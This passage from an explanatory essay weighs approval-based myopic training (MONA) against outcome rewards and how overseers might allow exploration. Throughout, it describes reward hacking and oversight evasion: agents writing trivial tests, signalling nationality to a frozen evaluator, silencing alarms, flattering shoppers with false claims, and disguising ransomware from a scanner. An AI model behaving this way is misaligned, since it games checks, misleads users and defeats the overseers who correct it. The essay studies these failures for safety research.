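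Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than producing it. An overseer could ask whether a step would help her finish the job herself, which is very safe but limits the agent to plans she could carry out. Or she could ask how useful the step would be if the agent did the rest. They expect the second question to be the right one in many cases. For the bolt email, she wouldn't need to know what to do with the tempering temperature, but she would need some reason to believe that the agent does.

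### Questions the AI may not need to ask

That is a problem if she can't tell what the agent already knows. In Byrnes's second example, the AI working on the cheaper lidar says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. It might be telling the truth, or it might already know the answer and have learned that such requests score well.

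Suppose a wrong assumption about the limit would cost $10,000 to fix, and the AI has either a 10% or a 1% chance of being wrong. (These numbers are also invented.) The $225 standard saves $1,000 on average in the first case, so it is well worth buying, but only $100 in the second, so it isn't. The auditor can't tell the cases apart because she reads the same proposal in both. If they are equally common, buying the standard gains $325 on average after subtracting its price, so she always approves. If she could see how uncertain the AI was, she would approve only in the first case and gain $387.50 on average, which is just $62.50 more.

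Now suppose the information costs $600. Buying it gains $400 in the first case and loses $500 in the second, for an average loss of $50, so she always refuses. If she could tell the cases apart, she would buy only in the first and gain $200 on average. Because she can't, she misses that entire gain.

Of Byrnes's three arguments, this one is the most relevant to exploration. The auditor will mostly approve questions that take little time or few resources, but she may not approve a longer investigation, such as a month with the noisy light detector, even if the AI has good private reasons for it. Byrnes says that tools for reading an AI's internal state could solve the problem if they could show whether it was really uncertain. Without them, the auditor can consider whether she would be uncertain in its place, but the AI may have learned things during the project that she hasn't, and she may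 know things from experience that it doesn't.

The AI can still explore in its own thinking. In the version Byrnes discusses, which he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, the AI thinks inside a closed environment before each proposal, perhaps for hours and with a saved copy of the internet. The auditor scores only the proposal, so the AI loses no approval for ideas that fail while it is thinking. Because better thinking leads to better proposals, training still rewards the AI for inventing new ways to approach a problem and for recognising its own confusion.

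This helps with some detours. If somebody has published raw measurements from the noisy detector, the AI could find the pattern in the noise while thinking and attach the analysis to its proposal, so the detector would look like progress from the start. If nobody has taken the measurements, the AI still needs the month in the laboratory, and has to ask for it before it has anything to show. Byrnes also points out that unsupervised thinking is where an AI would learn to plan ahead and to anticipate its auditors, so this freedom makes the system less safe.

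### Steps that work for unknown reasons

Byrnes's last argument is that the AI won't take actions that are good for reasons people can't follow, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Go experts said that if they played moves in AlphaGo's style, "our teachers would slap our wrists". Long, careful audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss, but Byrnes doubts they would eliminate it.

An overseer might not have to know why a step works, though. In an online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety, asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale she didn't understand, and rely on stronger overseers later. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that this is probably important to how people get things done. By the time an overseer was strong enough to understand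 one such action, the agent would be capable of others that she still couldn't understand.

Dai then suggested that the overseer could approve the action because she knows from experience that it works. People use many drugs and recipes on the same grounds. An overseer with the records of 50 earlier detector studies might know that one in ten succeeded, and approve the next one without knowing how it would succeed.

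Christiano worried that the agent might know why an action that seemed to work was bad. Suppose an owner rewards an AI for protecting a network whenever no attack seems to have occurred. The AI could learn to interfere with the alarms instead of stopping attackers, and its methods would have an excellent record. Dai pointed out that people run this risk too, since someone who tries many defences and keeps whichever one silences the alarms can fool themselves. Christiano agreed that an overseer needs to reason from what has seemed to work. Doing so brings back some of the dangers of outcome rewards, but refusing to do so makes the agent less competitive.

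Past experience is also least useful for judging the steps that critics care about most. An overseer can use records to see how often noisy detectors prove useful, but no records exist for the first attempt of its kind.

In 2026, Byrnes described a version of approval-based oversight in which the cost could be greater. A person considers several plans a second, so human overseers could never review every plan an AI thinks of. The AI would have to contain a learned imitation of the overseer that judged its plans as it thought of them. It would then lose the freedom to think unsupervised, which one of the better replies to Byrnes's earlier arguments had relied on. Suppose the AI were inventing new nanotechnology and considered exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The imitation couldn't evaluate the idea, because the overseer wouldn't know what the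 words mean.

In the comments, Dai asked whether people already suffer a similar loss. Dai suggested that exceptionally clever people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao may have gone into mathematics, where checking work is easier than producing it, because other people can't easily judge good work in philosophy or long-term strategy. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but that such people also enjoy thinking about numbers.

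Byrnes had a narrower kind of approval in mind. Someone who takes pride in being honest may act as a person they admire would want, even if the admired person knows nothing about string theory. If an AI sought approval only for traits like honesty, the overseer's ignorance of physics wouldn't limit the AI's ability in physics. Dai objected that nothing would correct this imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes says he doesn't yet have a plan for building such an AI.

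### Does the loss buy any safety?

AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training is a serious handicap with no clear safety benefit. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training lets the supervisor wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, while myopic training requires the supervisor to decide at once whether sending the email was a good idea. AlphaGo learned from a simple program that checked who had won. Ngo estimates that building it would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had first needed to understand the advantages of each move.

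To show that the handicap may buy nothing, Ngo uses the relation between rewards and values. Take any approval score $M(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$, and define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An ordinary agent values an action at its reward plus $\gamma$ times the best value available afterwards. If the later values equal $M$, the last term cancels and the action is worth exactly $M(s,a)$. The ordinary agent therefore ends up preferring the same actions as one trained myopically on $M$. If planning several steps ahead helps one of them score well, it helps the other too.

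Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed that myopic training needn't produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. He defended it on the grounds that small mistakes in a reward can end up rewarding catastrophic behaviour, whereas small mistakes in approval are unlikely to. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles, which a person judging each move wouldn't have approved. Ngo's construction is safe only because it starts from approval scores, and it then makes the agent work out again which action deserves the credit, which the overseer has already done.

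Ngo answered that an overseer far-sighted enough to train a capable agent might also be vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If her prediction is detailed enough, it contains the propaganda, which may persuade her to give the paragraph a higher score. Ngo doubts that an overseer with less detailed predictions could train an AI to build a rocket, because she would need to foresee months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

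This argument may exaggerate how much the engineer has to predict. She can approve a bolt because it will bear the load, without imagining the documents the AI will write later. But that works best for designs she already understands, and the argument is harder to answer when the rocket is unlike any she has seen.

Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that they differed mainly over how an overseer could judge an action. Shah expected developers to build overseers that stayed more capable than the agent. For example, developers might have many copies of an AI work on parts of a question, or have two AIs argue in front of a judge. The agent could then become more capable than any human while remaining less capable than its overseer. Shah did not expect myopic training to work much better than ordinary training, if any better, for an agent more capable than its overseer.

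The MONA project has since given a reason to expect some benefit even then, because its method removes the incentive to set up a reward hack without requiring the overseer to detect one. The agent also isn't limited to what the overseer could do. Farquhar and colleagues note in their post that it could work at a speed and scale that people can't match. For example, it might run ten thousand ordinary experiments, each of which makes sense to its overseer. How much the agent would miss depends on how often the best route contains a step that it can't explain to its overseer.

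### Work with and without a reliable check

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof, however strange the route to it was. A developer can therefore reward the proof itself, and an AI that spends a week on an apparently pointless lemma gets full credit if the lemma turns out to be useful. If the checker is sound and the AI can't tamper with it, approval has little reward hacking to prevent, and rejecting a productive detour is a loss with no benefit in return. Competition would push developers towards outcome rewards for work like this, and it isn't obvious that they should resist.

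In philosophy, nobody has a program that recognises the right answer, so the final score is somebody's opinion of the finished argument. An AI trained on outcomes therefore learns to please a judge, as one trained on approval does. It still has some advantage, because a judge who has read the whole argument may see the point of an opening that looked hopeless when the AI proposed it. But she may also approve a polished argument that is wrong, and the AI can learn to use its earlier steps to prepare her to accept it. Training will reinforce detours that end in persuasive arguments, only some of which will be correct.

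The outcomes of long-term strategies often arrive too late to use in training. Ngo thinks that judging a start-up idea after someone has tried it is much better than judging the proposal, and that developers can run many such trials cheaply in simulation. But he accepts that any practical training for plans lasting years or decades has to rely partly on predictions. In those cases, using approval instead of outcome rewards sacrifices less capability, because the outcome rewards would also have been mostly forecasts.

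Approval should therefore reduce competitiveness most where results can be checked quickly and reliably. But Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for cases where developers can't trust their measure of the outcome or their ability to evaluate the agent's steps. So if approval greatly reduced competitiveness in mathematics, we could infer little about its effect in strategy.

### What a customer would see

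Competition can make the cost look larger than it is. Suppose two developers test their agents on the same 100 tasks, using an automatic check that can be fooled. One developer trained its agent on outcomes and the other on approval. All the numbers are invented.

| Tasks | Outcome-trained agent | Approval-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 62 ordinary tasks | Does the work | Does the work |
| 10 that need a detour the overseer rejects | Does the work | Fails |
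| 8 where the agent could do the work but a trick is easier | Passes with the trick | Does the work |
| 5 that neither can do | Passes with a trick | Fails |
| 15 that neither can do and no trick passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Passes the check** | **85** | **70** |
| **Does the work** | **72** | **70** |

A customer who sees only the test results would think that approval costs 15 tasks in every 100. The real difference is two. The approval-trained agent loses the ten tasks that need a rejected detour, but gains eight where the other agent only appears to succeed. If $D$ is the number lost and $H$ the number gained, the net cost of approval is

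$$D - H.$$

Even this comparison leaves out the harm a false success can do. If each task that only appears finished does as much harm as a finished task does good, the outcome-trained agent's net benefit equals that of $72 - 13 = 59$ finished tasks, and the approval-trained agent's equals that of 70.

If nobody could fool the check, the outcome-trained agent would have to do the eight tasks properly. It would finish 80 tasks and the approval-trained agent 70, so approval would reduce the total by the full ten. The example also assumes that the approval-trained agent never persuades its overseer to approve a useless step. Each task it lost that way would widen the gap by one.

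As agents become more capable than their overseers, $D$ should grow, because more of their best ideas will be ones the overseer can't follow. $H$ may grow too, because the agents will also find better tricks. Byrnes expects the first effect to become enormous. In MONA's coding experiment the second effect was larger, but the task was built to show that. No experiment has measured both in realistic work, so there is no good basis for saying which will grow faster.

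A developer might not notice $H$. In an online discussion in early 2025, one of MONA's developers described a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. The errors appear after release, and the company blames them on the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company also trained an agent with MONA, it might find that this agent's code caused fewer bugs and switch to it without knowing what had gone wrong with the first agent.

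Another safety researcher doubted that developers would pay for protection against problems they couldn't see. He expected them to shorten the optimisation horizon without prompting from safety research if the problems were visible. If the problems were hidden, he thought developers should spend the money on other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible, unless MONA cost very little or there was good evidence of dangerous hidden reward hacking. MONA's developer replied that a company that waited for trouble before trying the method would probably do badly at first, because it wouldn't have learned how to give useful approval.

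### Has anyone adopted it?

Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it caused a catastrophe. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

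They expected the balance to shift as systems became more capable, especially if a system looked able to copy itself, so their advice doesn't necessarily cover the agents of late 2026.

When a reader of the team's post asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked, Shah declined to speculate about the companies' reasons, but said he could suggest improvements to any AI laboratory. The team thought MONA was about as easy to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. The hard part would be supplying approval good enough for the agent to perform well, which they believed nobody had seriously tried.

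No laboratory appears to have said publicly since then that it trains its released models with MONA. This is only weak evidence that none do, because laboratories publish little about their rewards. MONA's developers have pointed out that it resembles some common chatbot training, which is also myopic when people rate replies one at a time and each rating affects only that reply. The methods differ more for agents that work through long tasks.

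The team hopes that a coalition of developers and others might agree to use designs that are good enough instead of pushing each system as hard as possible. The team thinks people would support this if they were confident they would still get most of the benefits they want from AI, but calls it a gamble. The agreement would be easier to reach if $D - H$ were small, and harder if customers relied on the test results in the example, where approval seems to lose 15 tasks instead of two.

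## Can approval be given in ways that leave room for exploration?

Approval can leave room for exploration, but most ways of doing this give up some protection against reward hacking. If results influence the score, the overseer can reward detours without understanding them, but she will also reward hacks that way. Reward hacking returned when MONA's developers tried this. Giving credit for what the AI would learn from a step seems to weaken the protection less, but it only leaves room for detours that answer a question the overseer already has in mind.

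### Six ways to arrive at a score

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The middle column applies each to the month with the noisy light detector.

| How the overseer arrives at the score | When the noisy detector gets a good score | Result in the MONA paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether the step would help her finish the task herself | She could write the software that removes the noise | Not tested |
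| 2. Predicts how useful the step would be if the agent carried on | She has reason to think the agent could write it | Tested, no hacking |
| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team | The predictor suspects a pattern in the noise | Not tested |
| 4. Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | She happens to find the software fix | Tested, hacking returned |
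| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent finds the fix and the simulator gets the noise right | Not tested |
| 6. Lets the agent finish the task for real | The agent finds the fix | Same as ordinary training, which led to hacking |

Giving an agent more freedom to explore also raises the risk of reward hacking. An overseer can reward a step she doesn't understand only if something besides her own understanding affects the score, such as the agent's later success. But success doesn't show why a step worked. If it raises the score of a puzzling step, training reinforces that step whether it was a clever detour or the start of a reward hack.

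The order holds less exactly for detours than for safety. An overseer who finishes the task herself may have no use for the detector, even though the agent could have used it. She would have preserved more detours by predicting what the agent would do, which is also safer.

Farquhar and colleagues left the search for the best compromise in a realistic setting to later research. Heath began testing the options on the list in the camera grid, using approval that was exact, noisy, deliberately wrong or learned from data. The runs were too short to show at what point hacking returns.

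### When the overseer sees results

In their loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results. A language model that was frozen during training read the agent's summaries and made the loan decisions. Each summary's approval depended on whether the resulting decision was right. This seems safe at first, because the agent can't coordinate with its future self.

The agent found a way to exploit the frozen model instead. In the made-up data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and refuse English ones. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the decisions changed.

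Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reached a more favourable conclusion about showing results to the evaluator. They studied chatbots that advise shoppers. People who rate a chatbot at the end of the conversation have to guess how well their purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the options had it when none did.

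Their remedy, hindsight simulation, has three stages:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer asked for.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the conversation.

The simulation can be imperfect as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then can't gain by causing them.

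Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, then had 200 people shop with one or the other. Utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
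| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two experiments are consistent because hindsight corrects a bad forecast but gives the agent more reason to exploit a bad measure of the result. In the shop, the forecast was wrong but the measure was right, since customers did want the feature they had asked for. In the loan task, the measure was wrong because it rewarded decisions based on nationality.

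Farquhar and colleagues classify the chatbot's flattery as a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent. For future systems more capable than people, they would rather keep basing approval on foresight and address flattery in other ways than include results in the score again.

In principle, hindsight simulation could also help overseers approve useful detours. If the simulator had been built with the information that this kind of noise follows a pattern, it could show the overseer the cheaper sensor before she scored the month. But the simulated outcome would be a guess if nobody had discovered the pattern yet. The shopping study doesn't test this, because it measured the opposite error, in which people rated bad advice too highly, and no shopper needed to take a detour.

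### Larger steps

MONA's overseer scores one step at a time, but developers can decide how much work counts as a step. Suppose the agent gets no score until it has measured the noisy detector and tried to write the software. By then the overseer can see that the noise follows a pattern, so the work looks useful, although she still doesn't know how the finished sensor will perform. The agent also loses no points for false starts along the way.

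Reviewing work in larger steps gives the overseer fewer chances to reject it. The detour that had a 33% chance of getting five approvals in a row would have an 80% chance if the overseer reviewed it as a single step, provided they can judge five times as much work just as well.

Larger steps let the agent fit more of a reward hack into one step. In MONA's coding task, for example, the agent could have written a function that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. For systems far more capable than people, steps might have to be very small, but nobody knows how small.

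### Longer horizons

Developers can also keep the steps small and let the rewards of the next few steps reinforce the present one. With an optimisation horizon of $M$ steps, training from step $i$ maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1}).$$

The sum contains the real rewards for the next $M$ steps, discounted by $\gamma$, and the last term is the overseer's approval of the final one. At $M = 1$ this is MONA. (Farquhar and colleagues print the sum with one more step, although a horizon of 1 means MONA in their experiments.)

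With a longer horizon, the agent can still learn detours that begin to look good within $M$ steps. If the horizon extends past the month of measurements, the overseer can take the pattern in the noise into account when forecasting, and that forecast reinforces the decision to start. In the camera grid, a moderately long horizon made up for noisy approval without leading to cheating.

Even with a limited horizon, later rewards can indirectly influence earlier steps. With a horizon of two, the reward at step 3 doesn't count towards step 1, but it does affect what the agent learns to do at step 2, and this changes the reward that step 1 gets credit for. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than rewarding the whole plan, but say its effects are hard to predict. An agent may also discover a hack longer than its horizon if the first steps happen to score well.

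Lengthening the horizon can also backfire, as in the two-path problem where looking one step ahead earned 91 points and looking two steps ahead earned −91. These rewards would produce that result:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | 0 | 9 | −100 | −91 |

Looking one step ahead, the learner prefers 1 to 0 and takes the upper path. Looking two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower one, because it counts the loss from the detour but not the later gain. It needs to look three steps ahead to compare the paths in full. So a developer who extends the horizon from a week to a month might make the agent less willing to start a project whose benefits come after a year.

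### Stronger predictors

An overseer can make better forecasts by consulting people or systems that know more than she does, while still keeping results out of the score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that she could use a prediction market or research project that takes much longer than the agent's own work, because developers can collect the scores in advance and use them for training later. A physicist who works on light detectors might suspect a pattern in the noise as soon as she reads the proposal. The agent could then learn to take detours that make sense to specialists but not to its overseer.

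But the overseer has to be careful about what the predictor predicts. If traders in a market bet on how much reward the agent will earn in the loan task, some might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward and have no reason to warn anyone, so the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they expected it to earn so much.

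The overseer could avoid this by asking the traders whether the work is worthwhile, but somebody has to settle their bets. If she settles them by looking at the finished work, the traders will predict what impresses her. A research team that explains its forecast is safer because she can check the explanation, but then the agent can take only detours that the team can explain to her.

### Credit for what a step would teach

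An overseer who scores apparent progress ignores the value of finding something out. Suppose developing the noisy detector would take three months and save 20 months if it worked, with a 10% chance of success. The average saving is two months, so the overseer should refuse. But suppose that a week of measurements would show whether the noise follows a pattern, and that the project succeeds only if it does. (These numbers are invented.) Nine times out of ten the work stops after the week, and one time in ten it continues and saves a net 17 months. Counting the week as a quarter of a month, the average gain is

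$$0.1 \times 17 - 0.25 = 1.45 \text{ months}.$$

So the week deserves approval even though the project doesn't. In general, the value of a test is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)] - c,$$

where $o$ is the result of the test, $a$ is what the project does next, $V(a)$ is how much that turns out to be worth and $c$ is the cost of the test. The difference between the first two terms is how much better the next decision is likely to be with the result than without it.

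Scoring information this way reduces the harm done by an overseer's pessimism. To approve the full project, she would have to put its chance of success above 15%, but 1.5% is enough for her to approve the week of measurements. She could therefore underestimate the detector quite badly and still let the agent test it.

The score still depends only on the overseer's foresight, so this approach keeps MONA's protection against multi-step hacks. But it gives the agent a reason to exaggerate its uncertainty, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that asks to buy a safety standard it may not need. The overseer also has to know what question the test would answer, so the approach can't reward a detour that turns out to be useful for a reason nobody had thought of.

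An overseer can score a step partly on the information it is expected to yield. This improves the approval rather than changing the training method, because an overseer who correctly estimates a step's value already counts what the AI would learn from it. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath scored steps this way.

### Vetoes without a progress score

An overseer could also block harmful steps without scoring progress. This overseer would allow measuring the noisy detector, because that isn't dangerous. It would also allow every other harmless detour, whether or not it was productive.

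But under myopic optimisation, the agent learns from vetoes only what to avoid, so it needs another reason to do useful work. Developers could reward the final result and let that reward reinforce all the earlier steps, but this is ordinary training with a filter. The filter stops steps that look harmful by themselves but not hacks made of harmless-looking steps. When the coding agent wrote ten identical tests, each test was correct, so an overseer would have had no reason to veto any of them.

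Farquhar and colleagues didn't test a pure veto. The closest they came was the monitor in their loan task, which only deducted points. It didn't stop the ordinary agent from using nationality.

Training against a veto can also select for harmful behavior that the veto misses. In one example, an agent whose ransomware is caught by a scanner learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Blocking the attack without deducting points wouldn't fully solve this, because an attack that gets through would still earn reward, while a blocked one would earn nothing.

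Vetoes work better where people know which actions are dangerous. An agent that manages the workload of a data centre, for example, can have complete freedom within safe limits. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that developers could set such limits for an agent working in the wider world, where there are usually many ways to cause the same harm.

### A budget for exploration

An overseer could approve a fixed time budget for exploration and let the agent decide how to use it, instead of judging each detour. Suppose she allows ten months for ten detours, each with a 10% chance of saving 20 months. If the savings add up, the detours save 20 months on average, and there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. She only has to believe that about one in ten will work, which she can check against the results of past budgets. If she approved detours individually, she would have to believe that each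 one had a 10% chance of working, however unpromising it looked.

An overseer who gives an agent a budget for exploration still has to decide what training should reward within it. If every step gets the same approval, the agent has no incentive to prefer useful exploration to useless exploration, so the overseer has to rely on the agent's existing habits. If the agent is rewarded for the results of its exploration, it has an incentive to explore well, but also to carry out any reward hack that fits within the budget. The overseer could reduce this danger by confining the exploration to a closed environment and checking everything that leaves it.

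Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested something similar, though with a program checking answers instead of an overseer giving approval. They split 300 training updates between "explorer" models and a "student" model. The explorers received 200 updates and earned a bonus for correct solutions that were unlike earlier ones. The student then learned from a selection of the explorers' correct solutions and received the other 100 updates, with a reward for correct answers only. The explorers would never be released, so it didn't matter if the bonus made them worse at other things.

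The table shows averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

| Training | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Reward for correct answers | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| The same, with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| One explorer and one student | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Several explorers, in several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

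The same bonus slightly hurt a model that received it directly, but helped when only the explorers received it. The results also depended on which solutions the student learned from. Punjwani and Goldblum discarded solutions that were wrong, too long or repetitive, and kept the shortest remaining one for each problem. A student trained on these solutions scored 52.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 49.8% for one trained on unfiltered solutions and 50.1% for ordinary training.

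The explorers also became harder to supervise because their written reasoning tended to give weaker support for their final answers. The students mostly avoided this problem.

For the lidar project, no program could pick out the months of exploration that were worth learning from, so an overseer would have to judge the exploration after it was finished. That is easier than judging proposals, because she can see the pattern in the noise, but it makes the score depend on results again.

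### Rewards for novelty and interest

Other experiments have had mixed results from giving a novelty bonus directly to the model that developers intend to use. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that a bonus based on the model's internal activity made its solutions more varied and raised the share of problems it solved at least once in many tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found little benefit for agents that search documents to answer questions. With a bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt had found, the agent could solve four new problems but could no longer solve three that it could solve before. It improved more with a plain reward for correct answers.

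A bonus can also encourage behaviour that merely resembles exploration. *CDE* (2025) warns that a model may learn to write surprising but poor answers, and therefore limits its curiosity bonus to a fraction of the task reward. That limit works only if the task reward is sound. An overseer who gave extra approval for unfamiliar proposals would need some other way to stop the agent from proposing things only because they are unfamiliar.

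A reward can encourage exploration without measuring novelty. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, gave models a small reward for longer reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. All their models began to backtrack, check their work and consider alternatives. With a reward for correct answers alone, only one model did so, and only in mathematics. Other researchers do the opposite and penalize length to make reasoning shorter. Rewarding length presumably encourages some padding too.

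An overseer could also ask whether a step is likely to lead to something interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a language model can recognise the theorems that mathematicians single out, for example by naming them or listing them as main results. The model was given the statements of two theorems from the same field, only one of which had been singled out, and ranked that one higher in 76 to 81% of pairs. A simple formula based on measurements such as the length of the statement and proof did so in 78 to 83% of pairs, and the model and formula combined did so in 81 to 87%.

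This suggests that models can learn what a community finds interesting, but it only weakly supports using them to approve detours. The theorems already had proofs, so the model was judging finished work. Mathematicians' interest may also be a poor guide to which theorems help prove later ones. Ranking theorems by how much later proofs relied on them picked the one mathematicians had singled out in only 58 to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

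*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) comes closer to judging directions in advance. A language model wrote formulas for how interesting a mathematical concept is, and a program used them to choose which concepts to develop next. The program discovered more in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields with these formulas than with ones written by people. Nobody in that system had to argue that a concept was interesting, but an agent that writes its own proposals would learn to make them sound interesting. Experts have already overrated AI research ideas that sounded exciting before anyone tried them.
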